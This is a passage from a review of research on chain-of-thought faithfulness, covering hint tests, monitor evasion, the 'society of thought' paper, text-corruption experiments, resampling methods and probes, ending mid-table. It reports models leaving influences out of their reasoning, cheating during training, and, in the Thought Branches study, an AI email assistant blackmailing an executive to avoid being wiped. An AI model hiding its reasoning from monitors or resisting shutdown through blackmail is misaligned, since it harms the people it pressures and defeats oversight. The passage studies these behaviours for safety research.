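Barez and colleagues accept in the 2026 version of their paper that hint tests may overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They also answer the objection that nobody demands such accuracy from people. They reply that in important matters a person's account can be checked against documents and other evidence, and that researchers can inspect a model's hidden states in a way they can't inspect a person's thoughts.

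### Easy hints and hard problems

A model can use a hint such as "the answer is D" within a single forward pass, without writing anything about it. The scratchpad view suggests that a long chain of dependent steps is different, because the model has to write the steps out. If so, the hint test measures the kind of influence that a model can most easily leave out of its text.

Scott Emmons and colleagues develop this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). The argument matters for monitorability because some harmful plans may be too complicated to carry out without writing them down (see the later section on monitorability). Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that chains of thought revealed when models were cheating on tasks during training. Barez and colleagues grant that text may be a necessary part of the calculation on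 hard tasks, and they recommend testing faithfulness task by task.

The argument is a good reason not to apply a score of 25% or 39% to difficult mathematics. But a model can need its text to solve a problem and still leave out something that affected its answer. It might need a page of calculations to work through a medical case, for example, and not mention that a doctor's suggestion decided its final choice between two diagnoses. The Putnam results also show that a difficult problem doesn't guarantee an honest account, since Claude claimed to have done work that appears nowhere in its text.

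### Which condition each experiment tests

Barez and colleagues treat the hint results as failures of causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness, but the hint test on its own checks only completeness. A chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor may still have helped to produce the answer, as the mediation analysis showed.

| Experiment | Condition it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Hint test and faithful@k | Completeness, for one planted cause |
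| Reversed questions | Completeness, for a bias inferred from the answers |
| Invalid steps in Putnam solutions | Soundness |
| Silently corrected errors | Soundness, and the relevance of the wrong step |
| Working backwards from 4 | Causal dependence and completeness |
| Adding 36 and 59 | Completeness, for an explanation given afterwards |
| Mediation analysis | Causal dependence |

The evidence against completeness is strong, although nobody has a reliable figure for how often the text is incomplete in the newest models. Causal dependence seems to hold in part, since a hint can influence the text without being mentioned in it. These experiments provide the least evidence about causal relevance, because most of them leave the written steps unchanged.

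## The view that the model simulates a society of perspectives

In the 1980s the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of agents whose interactions produce intelligence. The literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin thought of the self as an inner conversation among several perspectives. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that human reasoning evolved mainly as a social process, in which people gain knowledge by arguing with others who see things differently.

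Kim and colleagues draw on all these ideas when they propose that reasoning models write a "society of thought". They also cite research in which groups reason better than individuals, especially when some members sincerely disagree, and in which individuals decide better after imagining other points of view. They suggest that reinforcement learning may favour text that resembles a discussion because such text leads to right answers more often.

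### One model and no separate agents

The word "society" describes the text, all of which is written by a single network. In multi-agent debate, by contrast, several models, or several copies of one, respond to each other. Kim and colleagues say they don't want to take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

They also claim that the conversational form helps the model solve problems, and that the variety of perspectives exists in its hidden states as well as in its text. A chain of thought could read like a discussion without either claim being true.

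### Counting conversational behaviour

Kim and colleagues collected 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction following. They gave them to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters, which they told to write out their reasoning first. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four behaviours in each chain of thought:

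- **Question and answer:** the text asks something and then answers it.
- **Perspective shift:** the text moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- **Conflict of perspectives:** the text disagrees with or corrects something, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- **Reconciliation:** the text combines or resolves conflicting views.

Reasoning models write much longer texts, so they would show more of almost anything. To allow for this, the researchers fitted an equation of the form

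$$Y = \beta_{\text{model}} + \gamma \log(\text{length}) + \mu_{\text{problem}} + \varepsilon$$

where $Y$ is 1 if a chain of thought shows the behaviour more than once and 0 otherwise. The term $\mu$ absorbs whatever is particular to a problem, such as its difficulty, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. So $\beta$ compares models on the same problem after adjusting for length. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each reasoning model and an ordinary model built from the same base.

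| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

R1 does not clearly differ from DeepSeek V3 in conflict, the behaviour most like a debate. R1's chains contained about twice as many conflicts on average (3.2 against 1.5), but they were also longer. The evidence for questions and changes of approach is much more consistent.

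Gemini also counted instances of 12 social roles from Robert Bales's scheme for studying small groups. R1's reasoning chains contained an average of 2.7 requests for information and 3.6 expressions of agreement, while both were rare in DeepSeek V3's text. Antagonism and solidarity were almost absent from every model's text.

The comparison can't show where R1's style came from. Some of its questions and asides may imitate the conversational examples in its training.

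The behaviours were generally more common on harder problems. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the chains contained 6.6 conflicts on average, compared with 0.5 on simple Boolean expressions. But harder problems tend to need longer answers, and these averages are not adjusted for length. One exception to the pattern was logical deduction, which Gemini rated the easiest task. It had 3.1 conflicts per chain, more than the 2.1 for a task on logical fallacies that Gemini rated among the ten hardest.

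A human rater agreed fairly well with Gemini's labels for behaviours and roles. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.76 and was 0.86 for conflicts. This suggests that the rater and Gemini applied the definitions similarly. But under a definition that counts "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, a writer correcting a mistake always counts as one too, whether or not the text is a conversation.

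### How many voices the text contains

Kim and colleagues also used Gemini to count the perspectives in each chain and assign passages to them. Gemini then filled in a ten-question personality test for each perspective and described its expertise. It found five perspectives in R1's answer to a chemistry problem, including an "associative expert" that recalled similar reactions and a disagreeable "critical verifier" that questioned earlier assumptions. It found seven in R1's attempts to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." It found only one in DeepSeek V3's text on each task.

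*A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the paper's charts that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per chain and ordinary models 1.4. The personalities in reasoning models' chains also differed more, especially in neuroticism and agreeableness, but less in conscientiousness. Kim and colleagues point out that research on human teams has linked a similar pattern to better performance.

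To check Gemini's judgement, the researchers gave it 1,196 transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. So Gemini is good at separating speakers when there are several. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test didn't measure how often Gemini finds several voices in one writer's work.

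The instructions make this mistake quite likely. They list words such as "but", "wait" and "actually" as signs of a new perspective, along with error correction and a switch from calculating to checking. They also require Gemini to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives. Gemini could therefore count two voices in the triangle solution from the first section, although a student working alone might write the same words. Researchers could test for this by giving Gemini transcripts of individual people thinking aloud. If it found three voices in those as well, the count would mostly measure self-correction.

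The personality scores have even weaker support, as *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* notes. The researchers compared Gemini's descriptions of expertise with the debaters' biographies and found a moderate correlation, but reported no such comparison for personality.

### Steering towards surprise

The first causal test used a small model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from R1. Kim and colleagues examined one of its middle layers with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into features. Among 32,768 features, they looked for those active mainly in conversations and near the beginning of sentences. They chose feature 30939, which responds to words like "Oh!" and was summarised by Gemini as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgement. About 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational.

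They then steered the model with this feature at every token, at several positive and negative strengths. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Without steering, the model solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles. At a steering strength of +10 it solved 54.8%, and at −10 it solved 23.8%. Positive steering made all four conversational behaviours more common, and negative steering made them less common.

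Increasing one feature doubled the model's accuracy, an impressive gain of almost 28 points, but reversing it lowered accuracy by only about 3. If conversation had been helping the unsteered model much, suppressing it should have lowered accuracy more.

The paper's sample texts suggest that steering may instead have switched the model into a style it learned through distillation, the long, exploratory style typical of R1. The model may then have solved more puzzles because it searched for longer. Asked to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77, the unsteered model wrote one short paragraph that used numbers it didn't have, such as 2.5. With positive steering, it began "Okay, so I have this problem", tried many combinations, and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). The researchers adjusted for length when they compared conversational behaviours, but not when they reported accuracy.

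They also checked whether other conversational features would work by steering with 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features did about 4.2 percentage points better on average, which is statistically significant but small next to the 28-point gain from feature 30939. Most of that gain therefore probably comes from something that few conversational features share. The two groups may also have differed in where in a sentence their features were active, because the conversational features had to be active near the start of sentences and the paper mentions no such requirement for the others.

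Feature 30939 could mark a moment to reconsider, since surprise often comes just before a change of approach, even for someone working alone. Venhoff and colleagues (see the section on dual-process theory) also improved models by steering them towards particular types of reasoning step, and their explanation didn't involve conversation. Quanta Magazine recounts that in 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" and recommended a neutral label such as "G0034" until researchers could show what the part did. Calling feature 30939 "conversational surprise" makes the interpretation more persuasive but doesn't change the results.

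Steering also activated a wider range of features that Kim and colleagues classify as related to personality or expertise, which they take as a sign that the diversity of perspectives exists inside the model too. However, some of their labels contradict each other. Feature 26139 is labeled "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement" in the list of personality features and "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties" in the list of expertise features. Feature 14476 is likewise labeled as both emotional themes in stories and quantities and units. Since the model was solving number puzzles, the mathematical descriptions seem much more likely to explain why these features became more active.

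### Learning from dialogues and monologues

Next, Kim and colleagues trained two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown through reinforcement learning. The reward was

$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{correct format}$$

with nothing for conversational behaviour. Over 250 training steps, Qwen's accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common as well. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased at all.

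In a sample from step 120, Gemini identified two personas, one that tried combinations and one that judged whether the puzzle had a solution. The researchers interpret the word "we" in this text as a sign that the personas recognise themselves as a group, but people writing mathematics alone often use "we" too. The increase in conversational behaviour is also weak evidence that the behaviour helped, because rewarding correct answers reinforces even passages that contributed nothing to them.

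In a better test, before reinforcement learning, some models learned from dialogues between two, three or four characters and others learned from monologues. A larger Qwen model wrote both sets of examples for the same problems, and every example reached the right answer. The table shows accuracy during reinforcement learning.

| Model | Training step | Dialogues first | Monologues first |
|---|---|---|---|
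| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* calls this perhaps the strongest single piece of evidence, because the two sets of examples had similar content in different formats. For Qwen, the advantage was mostly speed, since the two versions ended up with almost the same accuracy, but for Llama the gap remained. Kim and colleagues write in the main text that models trained on dialogues reach higher final accuracy, which is inconsistent with their statement in a caption that both groups eventually converge.

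The example dialogues and monologues also differed in content. In one sample problem, two numbers have a greatest common divisor of 8 and a least common multiple of 112, and the model must find their smallest possible sum. In the dialogue, the first character wrongly rules out the factors 2 and 7, the second objects, and the first admits the mistake. The monologue goes straight to the answer, 72. Some of the sample dialogues contain a correction like this, but none of the sample monologues do. The prompt for the dialogues also included a note that disagreements could be helpful, while the prompt for the monologues contained only a request for step-by-step reasoning.

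The models may therefore have learned faster from dialogues because the dialogues included mistakes and their corrections. A fairer comparison would put the same corrections into the monologues, with a single writer who first rules out 2 and 7 and then notices the error. If dialogues still worked better, that would be good evidence for a specifically social benefit.

In a final experiment, models that had learned from Countdown dialogues also improved faster at a very different task, judging whether political claims were true. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* describes this result as compelling. But Kim and colleagues compared these models only with models that had no such training, so training on monologues might have helped just as much.

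### Four habits that need no conversation

A simpler explanation is available in work that Gandhi and colleagues published in 2025. As Kim and colleagues describe it, that work identified four cognitive behaviours that make models better at reasoning:

- **Verification:** checking a result against the target, as in "25 is not equal to 22".
- **Backtracking:** abandoning an approach that isn't working and trying another.
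- **Subgoal setting:** aiming first for an intermediate result, such as a number close to half the target.
- **Backward chaining:** starting from the target and working back to the numbers given.

One person can do all of these alone. If these behaviors produce the gains, a chain of thought may sound like a conversation simply because its writer keeps checking results and changing course.

Kim and colleagues accept that the four behaviours matter, but argue that conversation encourages them and also helps directly. To separate the two effects, they used Gemini to count the cognitive behaviours, with different instructions. They then fitted a structural equation model, which uses linked regressions to divide an overall effect among possible paths. In the steering experiment, the effect through the cognitive behaviours was 0.066 and the direct effect was 0.228, so the cognitive behaviours accounted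 for about 22% of the total.

The researchers conclude that conversational features also help directly, but "directly" means only that part of the gain did not come through the four behaviours as Gemini counted them. That part would include any benefit from a longer search or from checking that Gemini missed.

They ran a similar analysis to explain why R1 and QwQ-32B were more accurate than the ordinary models. Conversational behaviours and social roles accounted for 0.07 of the difference directly and 0.01 through the cognitive behaviours, which on their own accounted for almost nothing. They assumed in their equations that conversation leads to checking and backtracking, and never the reverse, so the results support the social explanation less than they first appear to.

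Gemini also seems to have counted the same words as both conversation and checking. One passage from the reinforcement learning experiment lists four failed attempts to make 14, each followed by a remark that the result isn't 14. Gemini scored this passage as four questions and answers, four perspective shifts, four conflicts of perspectives and four verifications. When the same lines count as both, we can't use statistics to tell which of the two helped.

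The individual results don't suggest that debate helps either. With the other measures held constant, each extra perspective shift or conflict was associated with accuracy about 0.6 percentage points lower. Accuracy was higher with positive roles, such as agreement, and with questions that the text went on to answer. Shifts and conflicts may simply be more common on problems that are hard for the model, but the result is still some evidence against the theory that disagreement improves the answers.

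### How strongly different versions state the claim

According to the January 2026 paper's abstract, social behaviours "together account for the accuracy advantage" of reasoning models, while the figure for their share in a caption is more than 20%. Kim and colleagues put the share at over 60% in an undated abstract on Google Research's website.

The January paper's supplement contains a similar discrepancy. The part of the advantage that none of the measured behaviours explain is 0.06 in the text but 0.253 in the table. The social paths add up to 0.08, which would be about 57% of the whole advantage if the unexplained part were 0.06, and about 24% if it were 0.253.

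The Google Research abstract also reports that models learn faster from dialogues than from answers alone, even when the dialogues reach wrong answers. That would suggest that models learn something from the form of the text, but the useful part could again be the checking and backtracking. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, Kim and colleagues state only that learning from dialogues speeds up improvement over base models. They no longer describe the gain as substantial or mention monologues there, although the comparison with monologues most directly tests whether conversation helps.

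Popular accounts went further than the paper. The Decoder's *Study finds AI reasoning models generate a "society of thought"* described voices "essentially arguing with each other" inside the model. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 444*, treated the paper as part of the evidence that language models are "becoming alive", in the sense that they must represent the world, and even other minds, to solve hard problems. James Evans, one of the paper's authors, wrote that the models "spontaneously generate internal debates among simulated agents", a stronger claim than the paper makes, since it declines to take sides.

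There are few independent replications, if any. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* is more favourable to the study than the objections above suggest. It accepts that there is strong evidence that dialogue helps, but points out that steering can't rule out a hidden process that produces both the dialogue and the better reasoning. It describes three possibilities that fit the results equally well. Models may have learned that certain patterns of speech are useful and repeat them. They may contain representations of distinct reasoners that exchange ideas. Or they may combine competing hypotheses in some other way that happens to produce text resembling a conversation.

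If a model did represent distinct reasoners, researchers might find a stable pattern in its hidden states that recurred whenever the "critical verifier" in the chemistry problem spoke. Suppressing that pattern should then remove the verifier's objections without affecting the other voices. Kim and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because they steer a single marker of surprise and count how many kinds of feature become active.

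## Whether the meaning of the written steps affects the answer

In the first section's example, an experimenter changes "169" to "196" partway through the triangle problem. On the dual-process view, the written steps are the slow thinking that leads to the answer, so changing their meaning should change the answer. The same should be true on the society view, because an objection can only help if the later text takes account of it. On the retrieval account, meaning should matter little, as long as the text makes a right answer more likely. The scratchpad view is compatible with either result, since working memory could be in plain English or in a code.

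Some researchers test whether the meaning of the written steps matters by corrupting the steps of a model that is already trained. Others train new models on steps that have been made meaningless. The two methods can give different results, because a model that has learned to answer without meaningful steps may work differently from one that has learned to write them.

### Cutting the text short and adding mistakes

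*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters in the period before reasoning models existed. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, writing chains of thought that averaged only four sentences. The researchers cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an immediate answer. Having the whole chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

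They also planted mistakes. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. Another model changed the 24% to 20%. The original model continued from there, calculated 6%, and chose 4.67% because 6% wasn't among the options. The planted mistakes also had the most effect on AQuA and the least on the easiest science questions.

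Without a chain of thought, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right but only 28% of the AQuA questions. It makes sense that a model would rely on its text more when it can't answer without it. But text can evidently also change a model's answers without improving them. On one set of logic questions, writing a chain improved accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the text more than they did on any other set except AQuA.

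When Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the chains of thought, accuracy stayed about the same. This is evidence against a private code like the one Levy and colleagues imagined, or at least against one that depends on exact wording.

In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and altered the text much more heavily. They took finished chains from three open models with 32 to 671 billion parameters, altered them, and made each model complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is". On AIME problems, shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Masking every letter did not lower accuracy, but masking every digit reduced it to zero. They state that line order hardly matters in any subject, but in their own programming results, shuffling the lines reduced the smallest model's accuracy from 56% to 46%.

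A finished chain usually contains the answer, so masking the digits hides it while masking the letters does not. The experiment therefore shows what a model needs to find an answer already written in its text, which may be much less than it needed to work the answer out.

### Training on the steps of a different maze

Kambhampati's group asked whether models need meaningful steps to learn from. In Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Semantics*, the task was to write a path from start to goal through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* solved each maze first. It keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

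$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Whenever A* adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it prints the cell's coordinates and both numbers. These printed lines served as the chain of thought, and a program could check every one of them.

The researchers trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes each. Some models trained on only mazes and paths. Others also trained on the correct A* steps, and a third group trained on the steps A* had taken in an unrelated maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each group solved.

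| Training mazes | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct steps | Steps from another maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | Same kind | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| No loops | Open caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

Models trained on the wrong steps never wrote a valid set of steps, but they usually solved more mazes. The researchers also trained the models further, rewarding correct paths. For the model trained on correct steps and random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that came with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

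This strongly supports the group's claim that text can be useful without meaning anything to a human reader, but it doesn't show that models ignore meaningful steps when they have them. A model trained on correct steps may rely on them, so a mistake in the steps could lead it to a wrong path. That might explain why the model sometimes did worse.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the training steps. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they swapped more. They conclude that it matters more for steps to be consistent than correct. But it is hard to see why a few wrong steps would reduce accuracy if models made no use of correct ones.

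It is also unclear why steps from the wrong maze help so much compared with no steps. They may teach the model general facts about grids, such as which cells are next to each other. They may also let it do more computation before it answers, as filler dots do for some models.

### Where irrelevant steps stop helping

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found a limit. They trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems, such as working out how many organs the animals in a salt marsh have. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and a program can identify which quantities each step should use.

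Models trained on steps from other problems still got 82% of answers right on problems of the lengths seen in training. But most of that success came from short problems. The models solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 30% of those with eleven, and 20% of those with fifteen. On the fifteen-operation problems, always answering "0" would score about 15%, and a model trained on correct steps scored 98.8%.

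The scratchpad view explains this well, because only the longer calculations need the text to hold intermediate results. This limit may not have applied to the maze models because their answers were long. A model writes a path one move at a time, so the earlier moves can serve as working memory even if the search steps are useless. The answer to a word problem is a single number, which has no earlier steps to serve that purpose. Neither study tests this explanation.

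Even the model trained on correct steps often wrote invalid ones when problems were longer than any in its training data. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of its right answers came with invalid steps. However, the checker is strict enough to reject steps that contain the right numbers. In one problem, the quantities A and Q both equal 21, but a step that used A instead of Q would fail.

Puduppully and colleagues also shuffled part of the training text. When they shuffled 10% of it, the model never wrote valid steps but was about as accurate as before, even on the longer problems. When they shuffled 30%, accuracy on fifteen-operation problems fell to 74.9%. The models seem to stay accurate despite a fair amount of damage, as long as most of the information remains.

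Larger models can also learn from flawed text. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on long chains with wrong answers did little harm, and that the structure of the chains mattered far more than the content of individual steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that chains from a stronger model, all ending in wrong answers, can be better training material than correct solutions written by people, but it notes that many of these chains were only partly wrong. A chain with one bad step near the end still contains a lot of good reasoning, so training on such chains is a much milder test than swapping mazes.

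### Steps that barely change the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, scored individual steps. They stopped the model just after a step, had it complete the phrase "The final result is", and measured the probability of the answer it had originally given. Then they made small changes to the numbers in the step and measured again. They repeated both measurements after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps. The score is

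$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p(C, s) - p(C, s')\big| + \big|p(C', s) - p(C', s')\big|\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the original answer, $C$ is the earlier text, $s$ is the step, and a prime marks an altered version. The first difference shows whether the model needs the step when everything before it is intact. The second shows whether a correct step can rescue the answer when the earlier text is wrong. If the four probabilities were 95%, 93%, 60% and 20%, for example, the differences would be 0.02 and 0.40 and the score would be 0.21.

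The researchers call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, which means an average change of at most half a percentage point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored this low, as did about 35% of Kimi K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's.

Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so the score does reflect how much the steps matter to the answer. The researchers also trained a smaller model on shortened chains. They report that this cut the length of its output on MATH by 66%, but their table shows a cut of one third, from 732 tokens to 488.

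Some decorative steps looked like careful checking. In one test, the researchers put errors into the earlier text but left a correct self-check in place, then selected the cases where the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. Steering the model's hidden states produced the right answer in at most about half of these cases. Decorative self-checks are a problem for the dual-process view, which treats such passages as the moments when slow thinking corrects fast thinking.

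A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless, though. The score depends on the answer the model would give if it had to answer immediately. A sentence like "I'll convert this to decimal first" can't make an answer more likely when the model hasn't calculated it yet, even if the rest of the solution follows from that sentence. The sentence also contains no numbers to change. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher, as one would expect if the measure undervalues early plans.

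Another approach is to remove steps. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, keeping only problems that a model usually failed without a chain of thought. They discarded everything after the point where the model could already answer, along with any sentence that gave the answer away. They then deleted as many of the remaining steps as they could while the model still got at least four out of five attempts right. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps were enough.

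The model may have used other steps the first time, since it might be able to fill a small gap without writing anything. The essential steps are hard to identify from the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them from removable steps with at most about 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

### Regenerating the text from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured a sentence's importance without forcing an early answer. Their method, called resampling, has four steps:

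1. They keep the text up to just before the sentence and have the model write the rest 100 times, with a new sentence in that place.
2. They have the model continue 100 times with the original sentence kept.
3. They set aside the runs from step 1 in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
4. They compare how often each final answer appears in the two sets of runs.

For the comparison they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

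$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p'(a) \ln \frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

$p(a)$ is the share of runs that end in answer $a$ with the original sentence, and $p'(a)$ is the share that end in $a$ with a different sentence.

Here is an invented example based on the triangle problem. The sentence is "Wait, the question asks for the perimeter, not the hypotenuse." With it in place, 95 of 100 runs end in 30 and 5 end in 13. Without it, the model writes something equivalent in 40 of 100 runs, which are set aside. Of the other 60, 24 end in 30 and 36 end in 13, or 40% and 60%. The importance is

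$$0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.95} + 0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.05} \approx 1.14$$

The sentence "That is 25 + 144 = 169" would probably score close to zero under resampling, because if the model started that sentence differently, it would almost certainly still calculate 169 a moment later. Later steps may well depend on that number, though. Resampling finds the sentences where the solution could have gone another way, so it can miss other sentences the model uses.

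Bogdan and colleagues found that the most important sentences were usually plans and second thoughts, such as a decision to try another approach. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence but mattered less. When the researchers instead measured importance by forcing the model to answer early, calculations ranked highest.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 (110 in binary) takes only three bits. The model's chance of reaching the right answer, 19, fell steadily until the thirteenth sentence, which introduced the plan to convert the number to decimal. Its chance then rose sharply. Forcing an answer right after that sentence would have missed this effect, because the model still had to do the conversion.

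The dual-process view and the society view both predict that second thoughts matter, so this result supports them equally. It comes from 20 chains by one 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers also chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single decision is most likely to change the outcome.

### Why editing a sentence by hand can mislead

As in the triangle example, a model whose answer stays the same after an edit may have corrected the error rather than ignored the text. A model can repair a lot. When Chen and colleagues deleted DeepSeek-V3.1's entire chain of thought, the model still solved 46% of AIME problems if it could write freely, but none if it had to answer immediately.

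A handwritten sentence may also be unlike anything the model would write at that point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this with a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the chains of thought, either written by hand or copied from other chains, and the rate of blackmail changed very little. When they instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with that meaning, the effect was much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. In slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, Macar and colleagues suggest that models treat the foreign text as "not me" or "not relevant".

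The problem is less clear in mathematics, where the model continued as if nothing had changed after 9% of handwritten sentences, compared with 32% of resampled ones. So hand edits can understate the importance of text in some tasks, but they don't always.

Deleting a sentence can also mislead, because the model may write the same thing again later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until an idea stayed out of the rest of the text. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on blackmail, though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Plans were harder to remove and had a larger effect. The researchers caution that these results don't rule out self-preservation, since the hidden states might contain something that doesn't appear in the text.

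### From small models to large ones

The maze models learned an artificial notation from scratch. A line of A* output has only the meaning the training data give it, and when the steps are swapped, it has no connection to the maze being solved. Large language models, by contrast, have probably learned from ordinary prose to use the meaning of their own text before any reasoning training. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they trained an existing model, Qwen3 8B, on the mazes. But they warn that its unknown earlier training makes the result hard to interpret, and finding paths through mazes is still a narrow skill.

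In larger models, changing the numbers in some steps or replacing a plan can change the answer, so the meaning of at least part of the text affects it. The claim that irrelevant steps work as well as relevant ones fails for small models on long word problems, and it shouldn't be extended to large models solving hard problems in ordinary language.

Other conclusions hold for both small and large models. A right answer doesn't guarantee valid steps, whether the model is finding a path through a maze or solving a Putnam problem. Both can also answer correctly when much of their text is missing or garbled. They depend more on the text when a problem is too hard to solve without it, as Lanham and colleagues' 175-billion-parameter model did on algebra and a model a thousand times smaller did on fifteen-operation word problems.

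The two research programmes conflict less than their titles suggest. Kambhampati and colleagues say they object only to treating the text as an explanation for users. They explicitly exempt research into how the text helps the model, and cite *Thought Anchors* as an example. A planning sentence can change the answer because of what it means, even though a reader who sees only the finished chain can't tell it from the sentences that made no difference.

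## Whether the answer is settled before it is written out

When a model writes "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", it may be working out the answer as it writes, or it may have had the answer since it read the question. Editing the text can't always separate these cases, because a model can use its text and still have leaned towards an answer from the start. So researchers also examine the hidden states to see how early the answer appears there and whether the text includes it at that point.

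If the reasoning text is rationalisation, the answer should appear in the model's hidden states before the model writes the argument for it. On the dual-process and scratchpad views, the answer to a hard problem should appear there only as the model works through the steps.

### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states. To find out when a model settles on one of four options, they run it on thousands of questions and save hidden states from many points in each chain of thought. They label each one with the option the model eventually chose, train the probe to predict that label, and test it on new questions. For a yes-or-no choice, the simplest probe is

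$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information that predicts the answer, but not that the model uses this information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other limits of the method. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could detect linguistic properties about equally well whether or not the model needed them for its task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes a stricter test, erasing the information from the hidden states to see whether the model behaves differently.

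### Reasoning Theater

The best-known study of early answers appeared in March 2026. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps. At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

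- **Attention probe:** a probe that combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most heavily.
- **Forced answering:** cutting the text off and making the model choose an option immediately.
- **Monitor:** asking another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which option the text so far points to, with "N/A" as a permitted reply.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the chain, but the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. The table shows the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, so a value near zero means that they improved at similar rates.

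| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
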